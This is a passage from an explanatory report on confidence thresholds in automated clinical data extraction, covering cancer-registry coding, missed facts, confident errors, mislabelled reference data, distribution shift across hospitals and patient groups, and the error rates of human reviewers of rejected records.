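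The plan listed several candidates to replace or improve the model, including Path-BigBird, a larger language model trained from scratch on 2.8 million pathology reports. According to Hanson, it raised the histology score from 79.25% to 80.69%. The score averaged over codes, which counts rare codes as much as common ones, rose from 33% to 37%. A model that focuses on phrases such as "non-small cell carcinoma" reached 41% on this averaged score. These are improvements for rare tumours, but they don't show how many more reports could pass the threshold. With a perfect ranking, the gain from Path-BigBird would raise the maximum histology coverage only from 82% to 83%, while better confidence scores could increase coverage far more.

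The registries did adopt one change, a model that reads all the reports on a case in sequence. When Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2023) announced it in early 2023, they were still using a model that read each report separately. By September 2024, Hanson described the final predictions as using this wider context. The change should help with the biopsy report that says only "carcinoma", because the model can also use the later report on the surgical specimen. It may also explain the rise to 32%, though Hanson doesn't give a cause. The 2025 manual still credits the MOSSAIC algorithms and mentions no switch to Path-BigBird or to a general-purpose language model.

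Grouping related reports also saves registrars time, without requiring a better model or accepting more machine errors. According to the minutes from April 2025, an estimated 10–20% of manual coding tasks involve two or more reports on the same specimen. The system now groups these reports so that a registrar can code up to five at once.

Speed is another reason for automation. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL research helps cut cancer pathology reporting time* credits the coding model with a critical role in reducing the delay between diagnosis and reporting from 22 months to 14, with a next goal of two months. The laboratory doesn't separate the model's contribution from other changes. The model is unlikely to account for the whole reduction, because most reports still go to a person and, under the registries' rules, a coded pathology report isn't always enough to create a new case.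 Some cases have to wait for a fuller summary from the hospital.

The registries apply one standard to data with many uses. *NCI-DOE Collaboration, MOSSAIC project*, an entry in the US health department's inventory of AI systems, classifies the software as affecting neither rights nor safety, which fits its use in statistics rather than treatment. The 97% target is based on the accuracy of registrars, not the needs of a particular study. An early national count of cancers by organ needs only the site, and De Angeli and colleagues' model could accept that field in about 91% of reports, nearly four times as many as for histology. A registry could publish provisional counts from those codes within weeks, estimate the counts for the rejected reports from a hand-coded sample, and leave the exact tumour types until registrars had read the rest.

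## Errors that a confidence threshold does not catch

A confidence threshold rejects only extractions with low scores, so it can't catch facts that the software never extracted, or wrong extractions that score as highly as right ones. Wrong reference labels distort the measured error rate, and the team then can't tell whether its threshold works.

### Facts the software never extracted

Suppose a clinic note reads "Anaphylaxis with penicillin in 2011. Rash with co-trimoxazole", and the software lists only the penicillin allergy. The list has a precision of 100% because its one entry is correct, and that entry may have a confidence score of 0.99. No threshold will send the co-trimoxazole allergy to a reviewer, because the software scores only the entries it extracts.

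Write $R_0$ for recall when the system accepts everything. At a threshold $\tau$,

$$\text{recall}(\tau) = R_0 \times \frac{\text{right extractions accepted at } \tau}{\text{all right extractions}}.$$

The fraction never increases as the threshold rises, so a stricter threshold either lowers recall, as it did for the 1,000 drug doses, or leaves it unchanged.

*MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026* (Karim and Uzuner, 2026) counts omissions separately from wrong values. Its system used GPT-5.2 to extract nursing observations, such as oxygen saturation and mobility, from 199 synthetic transcripts. The system had to find whichever of 193 kinds of observation each transcript contained. It got 2,236 of 2,721 observations right. It gave a wrong value for 103, which a threshold might catch, but 382 were missing from the output, so there was no value for a threshold to reject. Up to 147 of those 382 were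 formatting mismatches, because the scoring program treated the codes "03" and "3" as different. That leaves at least 235 real omissions, more than twice the number of wrong values.

Omissions are also the most common errors made by AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

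Some missed facts are only implied by the text. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* gives the example of a note that mentions regular metformin use but never the word "diabetes". In *MedError*, which classifies 1,187 extraction errors, implied information was among the three most frequent causes.

A form with fixed fields makes omissions easier to handle. If the form has a field for co-trimoxazole allergy, the software has to fill it in, and the answer gets a confidence score. But the form must offer "not stated" as well as "yes" and "no". The instructions in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) include this option for 17 clinical fields and forbid the model to answer "no" when the note doesn't mention the item. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) describes the danger for clinical risk scores, where software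 that treats a missing test result as normal can put a patient in too low a risk group.

Even with fixed fields, a model can meet the usual error tolerance and still miss many cases. Goodman‐Meza, Martinello and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs*, tested open models on discharge summaries from a Sydney hospital. Of 859 patients, 149 injected drugs or had done so in the past. The best model had a sensitivity of 0.819 and a specificity of 0.999, so it missed about 27 of the 149 and wrongly flagged about one other person. Those 27 errors made up only 3.7% of its 736 "no" answers. A team with a 5% tolerance could accept every "no" and still miss 18% of the people it was looking for. To miss no more than 5% of them, it would have to keep the error rate among accepted "no" answers to about 1%.

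A newer model can miss more than its predecessor. In tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 72B had higher precision than Qwen 2 72B (80.9% versus 76.7%) but lower recall (58.4% versus 68.5%). A team that compared the two only on precision would choose the one that misses more.

In Karim and Uzuner's work on open lists, a second pass in which the model looked for anything it had missed raised recall only from 82.03% to 82.18%, or about four more observations out of 2,721. Showing the model similar transcripts with their correct answers had already raised recall from 73.2% to 82.0%, while lowering precision from 82.0% to 78.6%. That is a good trade for selective prediction, because a threshold can remove some false extractions but can't restore missing ones. An extractor that feeds a threshold should therefore lean towards extracting too much.

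Fox and colleagues suggest that the second pass does so little because a model asked "is anything missing?" has no text to check. They made pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error and asked language models to score both. Across eight versions of the task, the models scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, counting ties as half. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in only 50–63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

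Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the consultation and then checked the note for each one. The better of two versions still flagged only 36.9% of notes with an omission, along with 6.2% of intact notes. The equivalent in extraction is to replace "list the allergies" with a question about each common allergen, which turns part of an open list into fixed fields.

Software can also score and rank possible omissions. Two clinicians reviewed the ten candidates that *OmitEHR* (2026) ranked highest for each of 25 AI-written hospital summaries. At least one clinician considered 141 of the 250 candidates clinically meaningful, but both did so for only 71. A team would therefore have to define which omissions matter before setting a threshold for them.

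None of these remedies shows how many facts are still missing. To estimate that number, someone has to read a random sample of documents in full, including some from which the software extracted nothing. Suppose software finds a penicillin allergy in 800 of 10,000 charts, all correctly. A reviewer reads 300 of the other 9,200 and finds three missed allergies. That suggests about 92 missed in total and a recall of 90%. With only three misses, though, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 75% to 98%. Measuring the recall of a rare fact takes much more reading than measuring its precision, because most of the charts in the sample don't contain it.

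### Confident mistakes

Many high-scoring errors come from words that really are in the record but mean something else or belong to something else. These examples are invented:

| Error | The record | The extraction | A check that could catch it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | "No evidence of pneumonia" | Pneumonia | Ask whether the finding is present, absent or uncertain |
| History | "Stroke in 2009" | Current stroke | Require a date for each diagnosis |
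| Relative | "Father had colon cancer" | Colon cancer | Ask whom the diagnosis concerns |
| Date | A note of 3 May describes a scan of 12 April | Recurrence on 3 May | Compare all the notes on the event |
| Specimen | A, left breast: carcinoma. B, right breast: benign | Carcinoma, right breast | Link each finding to its specimen letter |
| Patient | Another patient's report in the chart | That patient's diagnosis | Compare name, birth date and sex |

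Of roughly 3,900 mentions of medical concepts in the hospital notes behind *ClinicalBench* (2026), 15.7% did not describe a present finding. Negation was the most common reason, at 11.2% of all mentions. Another 2.4% were only possible, 1.8% were historical, and a few rarer kinds made up the rest. Software that recorded every mention as a present disease would get all of these wrong, and checking that the words appear in the text would not catch the errors.

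Some sentences are ambiguous to people too. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* quotes a Japanese clinic note that reads "Diarrhea, nausea negative." This could mean that the patient has neither symptom, or has diarrhoea without nausea.

Dates were the main source of genuine model error in SCRIBE, the system described in *Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence* (Hoelzle, Brandt and colleagues, 2026). In eight cases, the model attached a real event to the date of an unrelated note. It rarely invented events, though in two cases it turned a suspicious finding into a confirmed recurrence. SCRIBE reads each note separately and then compares the evidence across the patient's whole history. In a cohort of 2,065 patients, this comparison cut the average dating error from 1.30 months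 to 0.67.

Repeated runs of an extraction can agree on a wrong answer because only the model's random choices change between runs, while the text, the prompt and the model stay the same. If the model has a 98% chance of misreading a sentence in the same way each time, five runs will all give the same wrong answer about 90% of the time ($0.98^5$).

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used general-knowledge and science questions to compare errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra runs with errors that varied. A score based on how much the meaning of the answers varied had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 for the varying errors but 0.36–0.54 for the repeated ones, about as good as guessing or worse. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so agreement between runs may become less useful for detecting errors as models improve.

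Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions and found that when at least 80% of 50 runs agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Extraction is usually easier, so the rate for medical notes should be lower, but a model can still repeat the same wrong answer across runs.

A second model from another family helps catch these errors, but the evidence on how much is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every run. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this is more common between more accurate models. The number of possible answers probably explains part of the difference. Two models can misstate a drug dose in many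 ways, but if both are wrong about a yes/no variable, they necessarily agree.

*End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning* reports accuracy after each of three successive checks. A small model extracted data on stroke patients in an emergency department with 64.9% accuracy. Rules about permitted values and formats raised this to 74.8%, comparison with relevant passages of the source to 86.0%, and clinicians' review of flagged items to 97.0%. Each gain depends on the checks before it, so the figures don't show which check would work best alone. A stronger model would also leave less for the rules to correct.

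SCRIBE stores a verbatim quotation with each extraction, so a reviewer can check the extraction without reading the whole chart. The quotation has to be long enough to include the context. For example, if the chart says "Father had colon cancer", quoting only "colon cancer" would wrongly suggest that the patient had it.

Comparing an extraction with the chart cannot catch an error in the chart itself. In *Lost in transcription*, a study of surgical ward rounds, 4.2% of the case notes were incorrect and 11% of patients had at least one wrongly documented plan. *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* describes clinicians who paste copied text into another patient's chart or forget to update it. A doctor surveyed for *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use* reported a surgical consent form in the wrong patient's file.

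If a note says "right foot" but the patient hurt the left one, software that extracts "right" has extracted the text accurately, and an abstractor reading the same note will label the extraction correct. The measured selective risk therefore leaves out such errors. Catching them requires a source other than the note, such as an X-ray, a laboratory result or the patient. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* analyses 1,655 comments that patients left on their own records, 590 of which concerned errors, missing information or disagreements. One patient was correcting a left foot recorded as a right.

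### Wrong reference labels

Suppose the abstractors' labels are wrong for 3% of accepted items, about the rate at which US cancer registrars make errors. Write $\eta$ for that rate, $m$ for the share of extractions that disagree with their labels, and $e$ for the true error rate. Whenever an extraction is wrong, either it disagrees with its label or the label is wrong too, so $e$ can't exceed $m + \eta$. Similar reasoning gives a lower limit:

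$$|m - \eta| \;\le\; e \;\le\; m + \eta.$$

If 3% of the labels are wrong ($\eta = 3\%$) and the measured error is also 3%, the true error could be anywhere from zero to 6%. If the measured error is only 1%, the true error must be at least 2%, and could be as high as 4%, because the software can agree with 99% of the labels only by reproducing most of the wrong ones. It might do so because a team trained it on similar labels, or because it misreads the same sentences as the abstractors. The team cannot use these labels to certify a 1% tolerance, whatever error rate it measures and however many labels it collects.

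*Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, the source of the 7.5% label error rate mentioned earlier, also tested a model on the same data. A hospital in Tübingen, Germany, used Llama 3.1 8B to extract 61 items per patient from notes on prostate cancer treatment. A medical physicist found the 7.5% error rate by checking the values that staff had routinely entered for the ten test patients. When the model's output was compared with the corrected values, 8.6% of its items had a wrong value, even after a majority vote over five runs. The mismatch rate was 16.2% when items that it missed or added were included. Staff errors were therefore common, but they don't account for the model's errors.

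When the software and the abstractors disagree, both can be wrong. In 24 cases, the software supplied a date for the first assessment of daily functioning where the abstractors' database had none. The notes contained a date in 23 of these cases, so the abstractors had missed it, but the software's date was correct in only 14. In the remaining nine of those 23, both were wrong.

Other studies have found larger shares of label error among the disagreements. When Hoelzle and colleagues compared SCRIBE with hospital cancer registries, they found 134 apparent false positives. Expert review showed that 64 of them (47.8%) were real recurrences missing from the registries, 38 were model errors, and 32 came from limits in the study's design. Correcting the labels raised the F1 score for detecting recurrence in progress reports from 72.9% to 84.6%. In *Harnessing large language models for reliable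 automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, the model and the human consensus disagreed on about a quarter of records. In roughly a third of those, the model had found something the humans had missed or misclassified, so the consensus was wrong on about 8% of all records.

Klusty, Solie and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records*, also found abstractors' errors when they compared a locally run open model with expert labels for 100 patients at the University of Kentucky. On review, experts confirmed that some apparent model errors were events the abstractors had missed. Klusty and colleagues don't say how many, but a few would greatly change the measured precision for a rare condition. Of the 14 strokes the model reported, three matched the labels, a precision of 21%. If three of the other 11 were real, precision would double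 to 43%.

The remedy is adjudication, in which an expert rereads the source and decides which answer is right, preferably without knowing which one came from the software. Suppose a system accepts 1,000 extractions and 35 disagree with their labels. The expert finds that the label was wrong in 28 cases and the software in seven. After these 35 rereadings, the error rate seems to have fallen from 3.5% to 0.7%.

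But the expert has looked only at cases that could improve the software's result. The software and the abstractor may have made the same mistake in some of the 965 agreements, so the expert should reread a random sample of those too. If 299 of them contain no error, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the agreements are shared mistakes. With the 0.7% already found, the total could still be well over a 1% tolerance, and the expert would have to reread almost everything to certify 1%.

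A second abstractor can prevent only some of this work. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* used two trained reviewers and an expert to label journal articles, but a later audit still corrected about a third of the "data sharing" labels it examined, mostly because of disagreement about what counted as data sharing. Medical labels have the same weakness when a form includes "history of stroke" without specifying whether a suspected stroke counts. Writing a definition takes less work than adjudicating every such case afterwards.

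## New hospitals, rare diseases and patient groups

The guarantees described earlier don't cover distribution shift. When documents come from a new hospital, follow a new template or go through a new version of the model, the error rate among accepted items can change even though the threshold stays the same.

### Coverage falls or errors rise

If new documents lower the model's confidence scores, the system accepts fewer items, and the team notices because reviewers have more work. If the model makes more errors on the new documents but its scores don't fall, coverage stays the same and the errors enter the database unnoticed.

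Errors can also increase when the model reads each kind of document as well as before. Let $w_g$ be the share of items that come from group $g$, $c_g$ the coverage within that group and $r_g$ its selective risk. Then

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_g w_g\, c_g\, r_g}{\sum_g w_g\, c_g}.$$

Suppose a system accepts 80% of the items in typed notes and 60% of the items in scanned letters, and that 1% of the accepted items from notes and 6% of those from letters are wrong. If scanned letters supply a tenth of all items, selective risk (the error rate among accepted items) is 1.4%. If a new clinic joins and scanned letters then supply half, selective risk rises to 3.1%, while coverage falls only from 78% to 70%.

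Salem and colleagues created this kind of shift with school science questions. They set a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. For the model that exceeded the 10% limit in nearly half of the trials, the average error rate rose from 7.0% to 9.9%.

Coverage can change sharply between groups of patients. In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, a study of scans rather than text, one model's threshold was meant to keep 70% of cases but kept only 40.7% in a second cohort. Other models kept 8 to 13 percentage points more than intended.

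A threshold can become less reliable even as it rejects more answers. When Salem and colleagues changed their prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning, coverage under the old threshold fell from 87% to 67%, but the error rate among accepted answers rose from 7% to 20%. A team that saw only the extra rejections might have mistaken them for appropriate caution. Rewording the prompt in formal language had almost no effect, so a team has to test each change.

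A threshold set on short documents can also miss too many errors in longer ones. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) flagged sentences in AI-written medical summaries that the source might not support. They set thresholds so that at most 15% of documents would contain an unsupported sentence that wasn't flagged. On one hospital's discharge summaries, a threshold set on short documents missed unsupported sentences in 17.5% of long ones, which have more sentences that could be wrong. The other four document collections stayed within the limit.

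A change in coding rules is harder to notice because it changes the correct answer without changing the text. If a new manual makes a borderline tumour reportable, every confident "not reportable" for that tumour becomes an error. The confidence scores and coverage stay the same, so only labels assigned under the new rules would reveal these errors.

Suppliers can change models without any action by the hospital. *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026) mentions this as a drawback of hosted models, because a new version makes results harder to reproduce. The software around a model can also change the text the model receives, as happened at the Kentucky Cancer Registry.

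### Discarding reports in Kentucky

In *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the registries' first step, which is to screen reports for reportable cancers. The system automatically discards reports that the model marks as not reportable, and a specialist reads the rest. A false negative is therefore a reportable finding that no one sees, although the registry may still learn of the cancer from another report on the same patient.

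Since November 2023, Kentucky has used a model trained on reports from Seattle. It was 98.6% accurate in Seattle but about 88% accurate on a test set of 418,166 Kentucky reports, mainly because of false alarms. Hands and colleagues trained three versions of a network with the same design on 1.38 million Kentucky reports. Two of the versions put extra weight on catching reportable findings. Except for the exact counts, the counts below come from the published rates.

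| Model | False-negative rate | Reports missed | False-positive rate | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seattle | 0.010 | 1,550 | 0.183 | 48,200 |
| Kentucky, no extra weight | 0.024 | 3,700 | 0.021 | 5,500 |
| Kentucky, 15 to 1 | 0.003 | 478 | 0.097 | 25,448 |
| Kentucky, 30 to 1 | 0.002 | 310 | 0.128 | 33,700 |

The team wanted to miss as few reportable findings as possible while keeping the false-positive rate under 10%, so that staff could manage the reading. They therefore chose the 15-to-1 version. Compared with the version with no extra weight, it produces about six more false alarms for each additional reportable finding it catches. Moving from 15-to-1 to 30-to-1 would have added roughly 50 false alarms for each additional finding. The version with no extra weight had the best F1 score, but it would have missed about eight times as many reportable findings as the 15-to-1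 version.

The chosen model would discard 57% of the test reports, and about 0.2% of those discards would be wrong. The Seattle model would discard 52%, with an error rate of about 0.7%.

Misses were concentrated in rare cancers. Among reports linked to known cases, the false-negative rate was 0.0001 for breast cancer and 0.0005 for lung cancer, and the highest rates were for sites such as the tongue, mouth and gum. Hands and colleagues read 30 of the 478 missed reports and found nothing reportable in 26, so those labels were probably wrong. The other four involved rare conditions, including a benign brain condition and a rare head and neck cancer. The true number of misses may therefore be closer to 60 than to 478, but most of them would affect counts of rare cancers.

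The labels needed checking because a single specialist had sorted the reports quickly and labelled anything that might matter as reportable. For a blinded audit, the team drew 300 reports labelled reportable and 300 labelled not reportable. Two other specialists read each report, and a third settled their disagreements. They reclassified 62 of the first 300 as not reportable and one of the second 300 as reportable. This lowered the estimated prevalence in the sample from 0.500, which came from drawing equal numbers, to 0.398. In the whole test set, 37% of reports are labelled reportable, and the same correction would lower that to about 30%.

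The audit also makes the false-positive rate look worse. The Kentucky model had learned from the same overly inclusive labels, and it marked 61 of the 62 reclassified reports as reportable. If such labels are equally common in the full test set, the true false-positive rate is about 19%, above the 10% limit. Staff would read the same number of reports, but more of them unnecessarily.

Missed cancers are harder to count. About half of the test set, some 209,000 reports, were reports that the Seattle model had discarded and no person had checked. The study treated them all as not reportable. If one of them did describe a cancer, the study would count the Seattle model's discard as correct and, if the Kentucky model flagged the report, count that as a false alarm. None of the 243 such reports in the audit was reportable, but the 95% upper bound on the reportable share is 1.2%, or about 2,600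 reports, which is more than all the misses counted against the Seattle model.

There is some reason for suspicion, because nine of the 30 supposed false alarms the authors read did contain a reportable finding. Ten of the 30 came from the unchecked discards, but the paper doesn't report how many of those ten contained one.

When the team reran the unchanged Seattle model on reports it had previously discarded, it marked 1.8% of them, nearly 4,000, as reportable. Routine software updates and new data formats from the laboratories had altered the text extracted from the original messages.

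### When the average improves and a group gets worse

A threshold can raise overall accuracy while lowering it for a small group. Suppose a model reads 900 reports from a large hospital and 100 from a small one. The small hospital's template prints the heading "Invasive carcinoma" on every report, whatever the pathologist found, and the model often extracts the heading as the diagnosis.

| | Large hospital | Small hospital | Both |
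| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All reports | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Right | 855 (95%) | 40 (40%) | 895 (89.5%) |
| Accepted reports | 700 | 40 | 740 |
| Right among accepted | 693 (99%) | 12 (30%) | 705 (95.3%) |

Selective prediction lowers the overall error rate from 10.5% to 4.7%, which is within a 5% tolerance. At the small hospital, however, the error rate rises from 60% to 70%, because the model is most confident where the printed heading leads to a wrong answer. That hospital accounts for 5% of the accepted reports but 80% of the errors in them.

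Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain when this happens. They define the margin $M$ as the confidence of a right answer, or minus the confidence of a wrong one. At a threshold $\tau$, the accuracy of accepted answers is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{P(M \ge \tau)}{P(M \ge \tau) + P(M \le -\tau)}.$$

If the margins within a group follow a bell curve, raising the threshold increases the group's accuracy when it starts above 50% and lowers it when it starts below. The proof also covers other symmetric curves, but real margins are often lopsided, and a group with lopsided margins can lose accuracy even if it starts above 50%.

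Jones and colleagues tested the idea on five datasets, two of them text but neither clinical. In photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy for the worst group fell as the system rejected more. For pairs of sentences, accuracy rose for every group, but unequally. At half coverage, it had risen from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. A third dataset was chest X-rays, where a model can learn to recognise fluid around the lung by the tube that drains it. The model then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not have treated yet.

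To remedy this, they trained the model to reduce the loss in whichever group had the highest loss, instead of the average loss. Rejection then improved accuracy for the worst group on all five datasets. The method requires a group label for every training example, so it can't help a group that nobody has identified.

Selective prediction can also work less well for some conditions than for others. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) predicted 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from structured records and chest X-rays, with no free text. Their main model had an AUROC of 0.739 when it answered for every patient, but an average of 0.705 across levels of rejection. Its calibration error was about 2 percentage points overall but 49 points among patients who had the condition being predicted. The researchers conclude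 that overconfidence makes rejection fail, especially for less common conditions.

The 49-point gap is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems. If 10% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a probability of 10%, it is perfectly calibrated, yet its probability is 90 points too low for each patient who has the condition. Part of the gap therefore reflects how rare the conditions are. The fall in AUROC also doesn't show that more of the accepted answers were wrong, because AUROC measures how well the model ranks the accepted patients, not its error rate on them. The study does show that a model can have good overall calibration and still give confident "no" answers for many patients who have the disease. A team has to measure recall among accepted answers separately for each condition.

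Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average AUROC under rejection to 0.764. Lechuga López and colleagues still consider the benefit limited because it varied widely between conditions and was rarely statistically significant.

### Evidence by age, sex, ethnicity and language

There is very little evidence on how rejection affects different groups of patients in clinical text. The orthopaedic notes that Ali and colleagues sorted into diagnostic categories come closest, because the results are available by language:

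| Language | Accuracy, everything accepted | Coverage | Accuracy among accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 73.2% | 75.0% | 85.4% |
| Hindi | 71.8% | 72.0% | 84.6% |
| Punjabi | 69.5% | 70.0% | 83.2% |

Rejection reduced the error rate by about 45% in each language and narrowed the gap in error rates between English and Punjabi from 3.7 to 2.2 percentage points. Punjabi notes went to a person slightly more often. On this evidence, the rule treats the three languages fairly evenly.

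The evidence is shaky, however. Ali and colleagues describe these 5,000 notes as a random part of their test set, but the same model was right on 87.9% of the full test set and only 71.5% of this part. Chance can't explain a 16-point difference in a sample this large. The model was even more accurate on all the notes in the full test set than on only the accepted notes in this part. The diagnoses also differed by language. Hip problems dominated the English and Hindi notes, while spinal problems dominated the Punjabi ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

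Other studies report results by patient group but don't test rejection. In *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026), calibration error rose from 0.096 in patients under 40 to 0.173 in the oldest group. Using the same threshold for all patients could therefore give different error rates at different ages. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) describes a model that outperformed the others tested for most patient groups in one hospital dataset but did no better than guessing for Asian patients.

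Confidence scores built from token probabilities may also depend on the patient's sex or ethnicity. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compared the probabilities a clinical language model gave to words in sentences that differed only in the patient's demographic group. The word "refused" was less probable for white women than for white men (p = 0.043), which is weak evidence when a study tests many words and groups. A team could run the same check on its own extractor by changing only the patient's sex or ethnicity in a sample of notes.

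### Safeguards and their price

The most direct safeguard is to set the threshold again on labelled documents from the new hospital. Salem and colleagues measured how many labels this takes when a threshold moves from one set of exam questions to another, with a limit of 10% on the error rate:

| New labelled examples | Coverage |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 250 | 68% |
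| 500 | 70% |

Most of the benefit came from the first 250 labels, though a 1% limit would need far more. Borrowed data may not help a hospital. Adding the old labelled examples to the 500 new ones reduced coverage to 42%, probably because the old questions were harder.

Local labels also have to be accurate. When Salem and colleagues deliberately made 5% of the calibration labels wrong, coverage fell from 85% to 57%, and with 10% wrong it fell to 9%. The error rate stayed within the limit because random mistakes in the labels make a model look worse than it is. Labels made as hastily as Kentucky's could therefore greatly reduce coverage, and if they contain the same mistakes as the model, some of the model's errors could also go undetected.

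Separate thresholds protect groups from a change in the mix of documents. In the test with extra hard questions, they kept the error rate within the limit in every trial for two of the three models. A fuller method, which guarantees the limit for all groups at once, reduced coverage for one model from 85% to 48%. It also reduced the error rate from 7.0% to 1.8%, far below the 10% allowed, so much of the lost coverage went toward reducing errors further than the limit required.

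The system must also identify each document's group. This is easy when groups are defined by hospital, language or report type, but harder for ethnicity, which many records don't state. A stricter threshold for one group also delays review of that group's records.

Recalibrating after a change of model can also increase the review workload, even if the error rate stays within its limit. Bedi and colleagues generated their summaries with Llama 3.3 70B, then replaced it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Recalibration kept the average risk within the 15% target each time, but the share of summary sentences flagged for review rose from about 14% to between 37% and 62%.

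Between recalibrations, a team can monitor coverage for each hospital and document type with almost no effort. This will reveal a sudden rise in rejections, but to detect a rise in confident errors, someone has to check a random sample of accepted items.

Suppose a registry accepts 10,000 codes a month and tolerates a 1% error rate. Each month it checks 100 of them at random and investigates if four or more are wrong. While the true error rate is 1%, it will have a false alarm about once every four and a half years. If the error rate rises to 3%, each check has a 35% chance of raising the alarm, so detection takes nearly three months on average. By then the database will hold almost 600 more errors than the tolerance allows. Checking 300 codes a month, with an alarm at eight errors, raises the monthly chance of detection to about two in three.

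A hospital that supplies 1% of the codes will contribute only about one item to a random sample of 100. The registry would have to sample small hospitals and rare diagnoses separately, then weight the results by group size to estimate the overall rate.

Random checks are least efficient for reports that a model has discarded. About one in 500 of the Kentucky model's discards was wrong according to the labels, so rereading 1,000 of them would turn up about two errors on average. A second model can narrow the search. The Kentucky model flagged 4.6% of the reports that the Seattle model had discarded, and reading those 9,600 or so would take far less time than reading all 209,000. A small random sample of the rest would still be necessary, because both models may miss the same rare cancers.

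## What happens to the rejected records

A person usually reads what the system rejects, and people make mistakes too. The error rate of the finished database is therefore

$$E = c\,r + (1-c)\,h,$$

where $c$ is coverage, $r$ is selective risk and $h$ is the reviewers' error rate on the rejected items. For the 1,000 drug doses, of which the system accepted 700 and rejected 300, this gives:

| Who reads the doses | Software's errors | People's errors | Total |
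| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software alone | 60 | – | 60 |
| People alone, 3% wrong | – | 30 | 30 |
| Both, people 3% wrong on rejected doses | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Both, people 10% wrong on rejected doses | 7 | 30 | 37 |

The last row looks worse than having people read everything because the comparison uses 30 reviewer errors for both the 300 rejected doses and all 1,000, which implies that reviewers make no errors on the other 700. People would read the rejected doses either way, so the comparison depends only on the accepted ones. Automation reduces total errors if people would have made more than 7 on those 700 doses, and increases them if people would have made fewer.

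The selective risk here is 1%, but the database's error rate is 1.6% or 3.7%. A team that needs an overall error rate of 1% can't always reach it with a stricter threshold. If a stricter threshold accepts 500 doses with 2 errors, selective risk falls to 0.4%, but reviewers who get 3% wrong will make 15 errors on the other 500, and the total rises from 16 to 17. To minimize total errors, the system should accept an item whenever it is less likely than the reviewer to get it wrong.

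In *DeepTag*, Nie, Zehnder and colleagues (2018) describe a system that codes veterinary notes and passes uncertain ones to experts. The researchers measured accuracy only on the notes the system kept. For future work, they propose passing a note to an expert only when the expert would improve the result at an acceptable cost.

### Are rejected records harder for people too?

People as well as models can misread a smudged scan or a vague sentence, so reviewers' error rate on rejected records may be higher than their average. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence. In the study, 18 medical students and graduates marked the medical terms in hospital notes and linked each to one of more than 400,000 concepts. Those who worked without suggestions got a median of 76% of the terms right. On terms where the software's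 ten best guesses didn't include the right answer, they got only 52% right, so their error rate doubled. This evidence is limited because only five people worked without suggestions, and the terms the software got wrong aren't quite the same as the terms it had low confidence in.

People's accuracy still fell less than software's on some difficult content. Clinicians were 80% accurate overall and about 70% accurate on medical procedures, while an existing extraction system dropped from 48% to 24%. Human review can therefore remove many errors from rejected items, even if reviewers are less accurate on them than usual.

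The average can also be far above 3%. In *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025) tested 15 coders of varying experience on Swedish hospital summaries. Without help, they coded 60–62% correctly, judged against one senior coder's answers. To estimate $h$ for its own records, a team can have a second person read a random sample of the rejected ones without seeing the first person's answers, then have an expert settle the disagreements.

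### Showing reviewers the model's guess

Reviewers can start from a blank field or from the model's rejected answer. The second is faster if the answer is usually right, but reviewers may accept wrong answers that they would not have given themselves.

In a second experiment, Levy and colleagues filled in some of the annotations beforehand. Clinicians accepted the suggested label more than 99% of the time when it was right. When it was wrong, the median clinician accepted it 17% of the time, with individual rates ranging from 8% to 58%. The model's guesses are wrong for 53 of the 300 rejected doses. A reviewer who accepted 17% of those wrong guesses would leave 9 errors, the same as the total in the 3% scenario, and one who accepted 58% would leave 31.

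The clinician who accepted 58% of the wrong labels had above-average accuracy in the first experiment, so skill did not prevent these errors. Participants who saw a flag on each low-confidence label corrected no more errors than those who saw no flags. In selective prediction, telling reviewers that the system was unsure may therefore not make them more careful.

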